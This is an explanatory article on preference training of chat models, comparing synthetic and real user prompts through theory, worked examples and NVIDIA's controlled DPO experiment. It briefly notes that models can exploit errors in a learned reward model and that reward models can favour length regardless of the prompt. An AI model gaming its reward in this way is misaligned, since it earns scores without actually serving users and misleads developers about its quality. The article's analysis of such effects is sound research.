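# How the choice between synthetic and real user prompts affects the preference training of language models

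## What preference training is and where its prompts come from

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat assistant. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It then learns to imitate example responses to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training adjusts the resulting model, called the starting checkpoint, to give responses that a judge prefers. The judge may be a person or another model.

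Preference training needs prompts, the questions and instructions that the model responds to during training. Developers take prompts from records of real conversations, pay people to write them, or have a language model write them. Prompts that a language model writes are called synthetic, whether or not it was given real ones as examples. Synthetic prompts may differ from users' prompts in topic, form, length and difficulty. The mix of these traits in a collection of prompts is called its prompt distribution. A model trained on synthetic prompts may therefore improve less on the prompts its users send than on synthetic ones.

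### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as a made-up example of what OpenAI's customers typed. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple procedure that shows what happens to such a prompt in preference training.

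The starting checkpoint generates several responses to each prompt, and these differ because sampling is random. One might offer five concrete steps, another five platitudes, and a third only three ideas. A judge scores each response. The highest-scoring one becomes the "chosen" response, and a random one from the same batch becomes the "rejected" response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Sun and colleagues built their training set this way from 120,000 prompts.

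Scores become preferences through the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response, and $r$ is the score. If the list of concrete steps scores 3.1 and the platitudes score 1.6, the difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that the judge prefers the concrete steps. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

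People are slow and expensive judges, so developers often train a learned reward model, $r_\phi$, to imitate them. Its parameters $\phi$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The loss is small when the reward model puts the preferred response well ahead. Only differences between responses count: adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point themselves. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

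The language model then trains to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more, and $\beta\geq 0$ sets the weight of this penalty. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement-learning algorithms for this objective. The penalty guards against responses that exploit errors in the reward model. However, in *Training a Helpful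 and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its weight at 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

The symbol $p$ is the prompt distribution. With other prompts, the same algorithm and the same judge maximise a different average.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the objective above has an exact solution:

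$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

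$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the first step, the trained model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 0.5. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

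DPO in its original form is offline training, which uses responses collected beforehand. Online training samples new responses from the model at every step and has them scored. Offline training can suffer from response shift, because the model being trained becomes less and less like the one that wrote the stored responses. Online training largely removes that problem, but it doesn't change the prompts. In the PPO stage of InstructGPT, for instance, each episode used a random customer prompt from a fixed set and scored one response to it. Anthropic's early papers use "online" in another sense. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on fresh conversations with paid workers, which did add new prompts.

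### Where the prompts come from

Two public logs supply most of the real prompts in open research. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from some 210,000 internet addresses, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could also compare two models side by side. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their consent to publish the transcripts.

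The two logs differ in content. Zheng and colleagues clustered English prompts from LMSYS and found that most were about coding and software. In WildChat, a classifier put 6.7% of a sample of English conversations under coding and 61.9% under assistance or creative writing. The methods differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both logs, also finds WildChat more creative in style. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe models, often with adversarial or explicit requests.

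Some of the traffic may be automated. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of activity in a later, larger WildChat release and discards all data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them.

Real user prompts come from more than one distribution. Researchers call training prompts in-distribution when they come from the same source as the test prompts, so the label depends on the test set. For example, LMSYS prompts are in-distribution for an LMSYS test but not for a WildChat test.

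The second source is paid writers, who can produce prompts before a product has any users. But a small group can end up writing most of the prompts. Roughly 20 people on the crowdwork site MTurk accounted for about 80% of the data Bai and colleagues had when they selected workers.

Methods for synthetic prompts differ mainly in what the model receives to start from. Self-Instruct supplies example instructions and asks for new ones. UltraChat has GPT-3.5 Turbo write whole dialogues. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents SynPO, which starts from three keywords. The model first learns to reconstruct an existing prompt from two of its keywords while ignoring a third taken from another prompt. It then receives three keywords from a random paragraph of web text and writes a prompt around them. It produced 50,000 prompts per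 round of training. In a sample of 1,000, the prompts resembled one another less than those of Self-Instruct or UltraChat did, though this isn't evidence that people would ask them.

Developers have practical reasons to use synthetic prompts even though they differ from real ones. Real user logs raise privacy concerns because they contain names, addresses and confidential work. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of their training prompts and used no data from customers' production systems. Zhao and colleagues also removed personal information, but acknowledge that hashed IP addresses and browser data could let researchers link one user's conversations. Zheng and colleagues also point out that companies with large logs tend to keep them private for competitive reasons. Outsiders must pay to host their own service to collect real prompts. The LMSYS site, for example, used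 several thousand hours of computing on A100 processors.

Synthetic prompts can also improve coverage, since ordinary traffic may contain few examples of a rare but important request and a model can write more on demand. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used 42,496 human-written prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, then had a model write another 140,335 from a few examples.

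### How user prompts and synthetic prompts differ

The following two invented prompts have the same purpose. A user types "make this shorter, sounds desperate" and pastes in a cover letter, including the page footer. A model asked for a realistic prompt writes "Could you please help me write a concise and professional cover letter for a marketing position, highlighting my leadership experience?" The synthetic prompt is polite and complete enough that someone who knew nothing else could answer it. Answering the user's prompt requires reading the pasted text and guessing what "desperate" refers to.

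Length is easy to measure, but real and synthetic queries with similar average lengths can still differ in how those lengths are distributed. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries submitted to a Danish retrieval system with three synthetic sets of the same size. The real queries had a median length of 5.5 words, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. Queries that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote as natural questions had a median length of 14 words. When the same model wrote keywords instead, the mean length was 6.5 words, close to the real mean of 7.0, but only 0.2% of the queries were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real search queries were shorter than synthetic ones, in a small set of 51 human and 31 synthetic queries.

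The direction reverses in chat. The figures below come from Zhao and colleagues. The last column shows the share of user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic.

| Prompt set | Who wrote the prompts | Tokens per user turn (mean ± spread) | Turns per conversation | Languages | Flagged user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 ± 15 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 ± 261 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00% |
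| Open Assistant | Volunteers and other contributors | 33 ± 70 | 2.34 | 11 | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 70 ± 143 | 2.02 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users | 296 ± 1,609 | 2.54 | 68 | 6.05% |

In both search and chat, user prompts vary more in length than model-written prompts, rather than simply being shorter. Search logs include single words, and chat logs include pasted documents. A generator tuned to match the average length would still miss both extremes.

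Simulated users also differ from real ones in tone. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users hedge more and use more politeness markers, while real users are direct and often emotional, particularly about failed services and deliveries. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points to ambiguous requests and switches between languages in WildChat. However, the traits of synthetic prompts depend on the generator and its instructions, and better ones may narrow the gap. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tests the claim that model-written prompts are closer to real ones than filled-in templates are. It has people and models rank all three by how real they seem.

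To compare the datasets' overall distributions of prompts, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-2 7B, separately on the opening prompts of each dataset and measured how well each version predicted the prompts in the others. The version trained on WildChat came close to the best scores on Alpaca and Dolly, so a broad log of user prompts already contains much that resembles these cleaner sets.

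### Three things called "synthetic data"

A training example has a prompt, two or more responses, and a preference between them, and a model can supply any of these. The term "synthetic prompt" describes only the source of the prompt. Almost all preference training uses synthetic responses, since the usual purpose is to compare a model's own outputs. Synthetic preferences are labels or preferred responses that a model produces, whether a person or a model wrote the prompt.

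| Work | Prompts | Responses | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers and labelers | Models | Labelers |
| Bai and colleagues | Paid workers and a model | Models | Paid workers |
| *Constitutional AI* | Paid workers and a model | Models | Paid workers for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness |
| Sun and colleagues | LMSYS users, or a model | The starting checkpoint | A reward model |
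| Dong and colleagues | A model | Models | A model |

Much apparent disagreement about synthetic data comes from mixing up prompts, responses and judgments. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, kept WildChat's user prompts and collected responses from more than 50 models. They then fine-tuned the same base model separately on responses from each of six of them. Scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as judge, ranged from 13.4 to 41.0. This was SFT rather than preference training, but the same caution applies, because the choice of response model can change results substantially even when the prompts are real. SynPO changes all three parts at once, so its overall gains don't isolate the effect of its prompts. A fair test of prompts holds the response model and the judge fixed.

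### How the question arose

OpenAI had few suitable prompts for training the first InstructGPT models. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, so OpenAI's labelers wrote the first prompts. Customers then tried the early instruction-following models on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts per user, and ensured that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. SFT used about 13,000 prompts and the reward model 33,000, with customers and labelers contributing to both sets. The 31,000 prompts for PPO came only from customers.

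The same paper gives an early sign that the source of prompts matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions, and compared the resulting models with their own SFT model on customers' prompts. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model won 26.8%, where 50% would be parity. Classification and question answering, which are common in such collections, made up only about 18% of customers' use. But the example responses differed as well as the prompts, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. InstructGPT's advantage stayed much the same under a milder change of prompts, to ones that customers had written for the older GPT-3 models.

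Anthropic moved to synthetic prompts in the same year. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues combined 137,000 prompts from their paid workers' conversations with 369,000 that a model wrote after seeing about ten good human examples. They report, in one sentence and without figures, that training was about equally sample-efficient on either set. They did not compare synthetic prompts with prompts from the public. By December 2022 the synthetic share had grown, and people had written only about 14% of the roughly 1.28 million prompts used for reinforcement learning in *Constitutional AI*.

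DPO then made preference training take few enough resources that many more groups could try it. The 2023 DPO paper left open how well a model trained this way generalises beyond its training distribution, compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

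## How a change of prompts can reduce reward gains, in theory

To measure how well training on one kind of prompt carries over to another, let $P$ be the distribution of the training prompts and $Q$ the distribution of the test prompts. The average reward of a model $\pi$ on $Q$ is

$$R_Q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)$$

The score $r$ comes from the ground-truth judge, the scorer whose preferences define success. The reward gain is the rise in average reward over the starting checkpoint, which here also serves as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\pi_P$ is the model after training on $P$, its reward gain on $Q$ is

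$$G_Q(P)=R_Q(\pi_P)-R_Q(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The retained share of the gain compares this with training on in-distribution prompts:

$$S=\frac{G_Q(P)}{G_Q(Q)}$$

A share of 1 means that prompts from $P$ improved the model on $Q$ as much as prompts from $Q$ did. A share of 0 means that they brought no improvement on $Q$, and a negative share means that they made the model worse there. The share stays the same if a constant is added to the judge's scores or if they are all multiplied by a positive number. But it is unreliable when $G_Q(Q)$ is small, because a slight error in $G_Q(Q)$ then changes the share a lot.

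### When the source of prompts would not matter

The KL-penalised objective is an average over prompts. Rewriting the term for a single prompt $x$ with the exact solution $\pi^*$ gives

$$J_x(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where every probability is conditional on $x$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best probabilities for this prompt are therefore those of $\pi^*$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, they score 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The better response should then have a probability of about 0.88, whether the prompt makes up 1% of the training set or 50%.

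The distribution $P$ only sets the weight of each prompt's term in the average. If the model can maximise every term separately, the weights make no difference. So with unlimited data and capacity, training on $P$ would produce the same responses to prompts from $Q$ as training on $Q$, provided $P$ gives some probability to every prompt that occurs under $Q$.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right output for each input stays the same. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use the term for prompt shift, and separate it from other changes by splitting the probability of a training example into three factors:

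$$P(x,v,s)=P(x)\,P(v\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,v)$$

Here $v$ is a pair of responses and $s$ records which one the judge prefers. A pure change of prompts alters only $P(x)$.

Actual training is far from the ideal case. A cover letter that a user pastes into a prompt is probably not in any training set, so the model has to generalise from other prompts. Its training data is also limited, and it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

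### Four reasons why the source does matter

Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of prompts, so common types of prompt have the most influence on the shared parameters. Suppose a single parameter controls response length. The ideal length is 100 words for quick questions and 300 for requests for advice, and reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. The model would learn to write 140 words for every prompt if 80% of the training prompts were quick questions, and 260 if only 20% were. More data with the same mix of prompts would not change either length. A model that can distinguish the two types of prompt can learn both lengths, so this conflict should weaken as capacity grows.

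Much of the theory uses a simplified model, the log-linear policy, in which the same trade-off appears exactly:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big)$$

The vector $\psi(x,y)$ lists numerical features of the prompt and response, and a single vector $\theta$ weights them for all prompts. If the reward is also a weighted sum of these features, $r=w^\top\psi$, and the reference has parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, then $\theta_{\text{ref}}+w/\beta$ is optimal for every prompt, so the best $\theta$ again does not depend on $P$. If the reward cannot be written as such a sum, the best $\theta$ is a compromise between prompts and depends on $P$.

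Rare types of prompt also suffer from a lack of examples, even when no conflict exists. The density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ gives the number of times more common a prompt is in testing than in training. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by this ratio, which makes the average over $P$ equal the average over $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

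If one type of prompt makes up 80% of $Q$ but 20% of $P$, and a second type makes up the rest of each, the weights are 4 and 0.25. Weighting corrects the mix but adds no information about the type that is rare in $P$. A standard approximation divides the sample size by the average squared weight. By this measure, 10,000 weighted prompts from $P$ give about as much information as 3,100 prompts drawn from $Q$.

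Developers rarely know the ratio, so they have to estimate it. One method trains a classifier to tell the two sources apart and converts its probability $c$ into the weight $c/(1-c)$, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to correct response shift, and the same formula applies to prompts. A probability of 99.9% gives a weight of 999, so a few examples can dominate training. The paper caps the weights by adding a small constant to the denominator. Weighting can't help with a type of prompt that is missing from $P$, because there are no examples of it to weight.

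Training prompts can have good coverage, meaning that they include what the test requires, without exactly matching the test prompts. Jian and Yang prove a bound for log-linear policies, assuming that the training comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. If no pair of responses differs in politeness, for instance, the model cannot learn from the data whether the judge values it. Under this assumption, a model can learn from synthetic prompts that the judge likes concrete steps, then apply that to a cover letter it has never seen. The bound on the error in the parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples in that group. The bound is an upper limit, so actual errors may shrink faster.

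Errors in the learned reward model are a separate cause of loss. If the learned score is $r_\phi(x,y)=r(x,y)+e(x,y)$, the optimum for each prompt becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{e(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A reward model's error cancels out if it is the same for all responses to a prompt, but an error that favours one response multiplies that response's odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an overestimate of 0.2 multiplies them by about 7.4. Reward models can err more on prompts unlike those in their training data, so the prompts used to train the reward model matter too, not just those used to train the language model. For example, a developer might collect comparisons on user prompts and then run reinforcement learning on synthetic ones, where the reward model is less reliable. This cause of smaller gains disappears if the ground-truth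 judge scores the training responses in place of the reward model.

Finally, some prompts reveal nothing about the judge's preferences. Sun and colleagues derive the update for a common online method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which samples $K$ responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

$$A_k=r(x,y_k)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}r(x,y_j)$$

Scores of 3.1, 1.6 and 1.6 give values of 1.5, −0.75 and −0.75, so training raises the probability of the first response and lowers the others. If all three score 1.6, every value is zero and only the pull towards the reference model still affects training. DPO has a similar weakness, because if the judge rates two responses equally, the preferred one can only be picked at random. Very easy and very hard prompts can produce such ties. Whether synthetic prompts produce more of them than user prompts depends on the generator,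 the judge and the current model.

### An invented example

These made-up figures show how the mix of prompts alone can change the result. Suppose there are two types of prompt, short typed requests and self-contained questions. Users' prompts, $Q$, are 80% requests and 20% questions, while synthetic prompts, $P$, are 20% requests and 80% questions. Average reward on either type rises by 0.25 when that type makes up 80% of the training set, and by 0.15 when it makes up 20%. The last row also assumes that reward on each type rises by 0.20 when the training set is split evenly.

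| Training prompts | Gain on requests | Gain on questions | Gain on $Q$ | Gain on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ (80% requests) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| $P$ (20% requests) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Even mix | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training on users' prompts gains $0.8\times0.25+0.2\times0.15=0.23$ on the users' test. Training on synthetic prompts gains $0.8\times0.15+0.2\times0.25=0.17$, so it retains 74% of the gain.

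On a synthetic test the order reverses, and training on users' prompts retains 74%. Neither set of prompts is better in itself, so a reversal like this, which researchers have also measured in practice, suggests a mismatch between training and test prompts. If one training set did better on both tests, it would more likely have some general advantage, such as fewer ties among the sampled responses.

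### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Some qualities earn reward almost regardless of the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split a reward model's score accordingly:

$$r_\phi(x,y)=r_1(x,y)+r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free part, $r_2$, depends only on the response, while the prompt-related part, $r_1$, depends on how the response fits the prompt. For example, a preference for long answers belongs to $r_2$, and a preference for answers that fix the tone of a particular cover letter belongs to $r_1$.

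Averaging the score over prompts would be a simple way to find $r_2$, but one extreme prompt can dominate an average. Suppose four prompts could equally well have led to the same two responses. On one of them the reward model puts response A ahead by 10 points, and on the other three it puts B ahead by 1. The average gap is 1.75 in favour of A, although B wins on three prompts out of four. Mao and colleagues instead look for the gap $\Delta r_2$ which, once subtracted, leaves an average preference of exactly one half:

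$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r_\phi(x)-\Delta r_2)\big]=\tfrac12$$

In this made-up case, $\Delta r_2$ is about −0.31, a slight preference for B. A computer can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval, without using another model, because the left-hand side always falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises.

The prompt-free part can be large. When Mao and colleagues took response pairs from a reward model's own training data and replaced the prompts with random ones, the gaps between the scores stayed close to their original values. They also trained a small reward model on pairs in which the longer response was preferred 80% of the time, and its prompt-free part quickly became a preference for length. Prioritizing pairs with a small prompt-free gap raised the model's average from 50.6 to 55.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better of two responses higher.

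At the optimum, the factor $\exp(r_2(y)/\beta)$ is the same function of the response for every prompt. A model can learn it from almost any varied set of prompts, so gains from this part should transfer easily. This is an inference from the decomposition; Mao and colleagues treat the prompt-free part mainly as a bias to limit. Both views can be right, because a bias towards length would carry over from synthetic to user prompts as easily as a real improvement in clarity.

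A high retained share may therefore mean only that the judge's scores depend little on the prompt. Suppose that 0.10 of every gain in the invented example came from the prompt-free part. Without it, the gains on $Q$ would be 0.13 and 0.07, and the retained share would fall from 74% to 54%.

### Training for the worst case

In the example, the even mix gains 0.20 on both tests, while each specialised mix gains 0.23 on one and 0.17 on the other. A developer who doesn't know which test matters might choose the even mix to avoid the 0.17. Distributionally robust optimisation formalises this choice by training the model for the least favourable distribution within a set distance of the training data.

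Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply the idea to reward models, PPO and DPO, with changes of prompts as their stated target. For DPO the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{D:\,d_{\text{TV}}(D,\,D_{\text{train}})\leq\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;D)$$

The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.6 for the two mixes in the example. The radius $\rho$ sets how large a shift the training allows for.

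In practice, the method reweights each batch. With ten examples and $\rho=0.2$, it takes all the weight from the two examples with the lowest loss and adds it to the one with the highest, which then counts three times as much as before. Training then proceeds as usual on the weighted batch. Reweighting can raise the influence of a rare type of example that the model handles badly, but it cannot add a missing type. It can also raise the influence of a mislabelled example. Zhu and colleagues call the resulting excessive caution over-pessimism.

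Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithms approach the best possible worst-case value. The proofs assume a log-linear policy or a reward linear in its features. For the reinforcement-learning step, they also require bounded rewards, enough overlap between the current policy and the best one, and a probability of at least $\nu$ for every prompt. The batch size in that bound grows with $1/\nu^2$, so the guarantee requires very large batches when some prompts are very rare.

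If $Q$ lies within the radius, the model's reward on $Q$ is at least its worst-case value. But that value may be low, and the theorems don't guarantee a higher reward on $Q$ than ordinary training would give. In the invented example, the radius would have to be at least 0.6 to cover users' prompts.

Experiments with Gemma-2B suggest that a wide radius can hurt performance. The table gives the scores that Mandal and colleagues report after training on the Unified-Feedback dataset. HHH Alignment and MT Bench are test sets from other sources.

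| Radius $\rho$ | Reward model: RewardBench | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH Alignment | DPO: MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model gained at most 0.6 points, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5 on the two scores, and lost 16 points at the radius the example would require. Robust DPO did better, but it also improved on Unified-Feedback, where there was no shift. Extra weight on difficult examples may explain that improvement better than robustness to new prompts.

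Jian and Yang address prompt shift more directly. Their method, TPO, reweights groups of examples, allows for some wrong preference labels, and makes small changes to each prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. TPO chooses the embedding changes that raise the loss most, within a limit. Unlike reweighting, these changes can cover prompts slightly outside the training data.

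Jian and Yang simulated prompt shift by replacing words in the prompts with synonyms. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO's accuracy at ranking responses fell from 86.9% to 83.2%, and TPO's fell from 87.0% to 85.5%. WDPO, an earlier robust method, scored 85.1% on the altered prompts, but its score of 84.9% on the original prompts was two points below ordinary DPO's.

Replacing words with synonyms changes prompts much less than replacing polite, complete questions with fragments and pasted documents. TPO also keeps the preferred response fixed when the prompt changes, which is reasonable for synonyms but fails when a request for a shorter letter becomes a request for a longer one. The invented example is closer to what Jian and Yang call group shift, a change in the proportions of six clusters of prompts and responses. Under group shift, DPO fell further, to 81.8%, and TPO to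 84.6%. With a different, one-billion-parameter model, DPO lost only half a point under the same kind of shift.

Other work on robust training focuses on preferences rather than prompts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests its two algorithms under changes in preferences. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robustness should cover only the preference labels. It reasons that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, and repeated rounds of training refresh both, but people will still disagree no matter how much data a developer collects.

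That argument works if the new prompts come from the people the model will serve. If a generator writes them, more data makes the estimate of the generator's distribution more precise but doesn't bring that distribution closer to the distribution of users' prompts. A developer with even a modest sample of user prompts can estimate the distance between the two and reweight towards $Q$, without having to prepare for every distribution within a radius.

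## A controlled comparison of user and synthetic prompts under a known judge

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA compared user prompts with synthetic ones while keeping the response model and the judge the same. On held-out user prompts, training on synthetic prompts achieved about 93% of the reward gain from training on user prompts. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 test prompts, training on synthetic prompts gave the larger gain.

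### How the experiment worked

Sun and colleagues made a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the ground-truth judge, so its scores count as correct by definition.

The judge was trained on human ratings from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge predicts these five ratings, and the reward is their weighted sum.

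A reward model that predicts ratings gives scores that can be compared between prompts, unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Comparable scores are needed to judge whether one set of prompts is harder than another, but not to measure a reward gain, which compares two models on the same prompts.

The starting checkpoint was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 LMSYS prompts, with example answers from a much larger NVIDIA model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. They then built two preference datasets, one from 120,000 other LMSYS prompts and one from synthetic prompts. For both datasets, the starting checkpoint wrote the responses, and the judge's scores determined which response in each pair was chosen.

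The training method was evidently DPO, because the results for LMSYS prompts match the paper's DPO results to the last digit. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 256, or about 470 steps for the LMSYS set, with a copy of the model saved every 50 steps.

Sun and colleagues used 1,024 LMSYS validation prompts to choose which checkpoint and training settings to keep. They tested on another 1,024 LMSYS prompts and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. They ran the best settings three times, shuffling the training data differently each time, and measured average reward and the win rate against the starting checkpoint.

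They say little about the synthetic prompts except that these prompts resemble two datasets, UltraChat and Daring Anteater. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), the UltraChat paper, divides its prompts into questions about the world, requests to create something, and requests for help with existing text. Daring Anteater is an NVIDIA dataset of 100,000 conversations. Models generated about 93% of them, according to Wang and colleagues.

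The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) describes a similar process more fully. A model lists broad topics and then subtopics, which are combined with some topics that people collected to make about 3,000. The model writes a question on each topic, then rewrites it with more detail, because the first versions are usually very short. For requests about existing text, it receives a web document and writes an instruction such as "summarize the given text". Maths and coding problems start from lists of about 17,000 and 12,000 keywords. If the synthetic prompts in the experiment came from a process like this, they covered topics far more evenly than the LMSYS prompts, because LMSYS visitors typed whatever they liked.

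### Results on user prompts

The table gives the published results, with 95% confidence intervals over the three runs. The last column is the result for synthetic prompts minus the result for LMSYS prompts.

| Measure and test prompts | Before training | Trained on LMSYS prompts | Trained on synthetic prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, LMSYS validation | 5.245 | 5.498 ± 0.005 | 5.465 ± 0.006 | −0.033 |
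| Reward, LMSYS test | 5.284 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.487 ± 0.008 | −0.016 |
| Reward, AlpacaEval | 5.383 | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 5.635 ± 0.015 | +0.035 |
| Win rate (%), LMSYS validation | 50 | 71.9 ± 2.0 | 69.6 ± 0.8 | −2.3 |
| Win rate (%), LMSYS test | 50 | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Win rate (%), AlpacaEval | 50 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 73.3 ± 1.1 | +1.7 |

On the LMSYS test, user prompts raised the reward by 0.219 and synthetic prompts by 0.203, so synthetic prompts retained about 93% of the gain. On the validation prompts, the gains were 0.253 and 0.220, or 87% retained. The test figure is fairer because the validation prompts had already been used in choosing the models.

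Both gains are substantial. Training on either set of prompts lifted the smaller model above 5.469, the LMSYS test score of a starting checkpoint built in the same way from Llama-3-70B, a model almost nine times as large.

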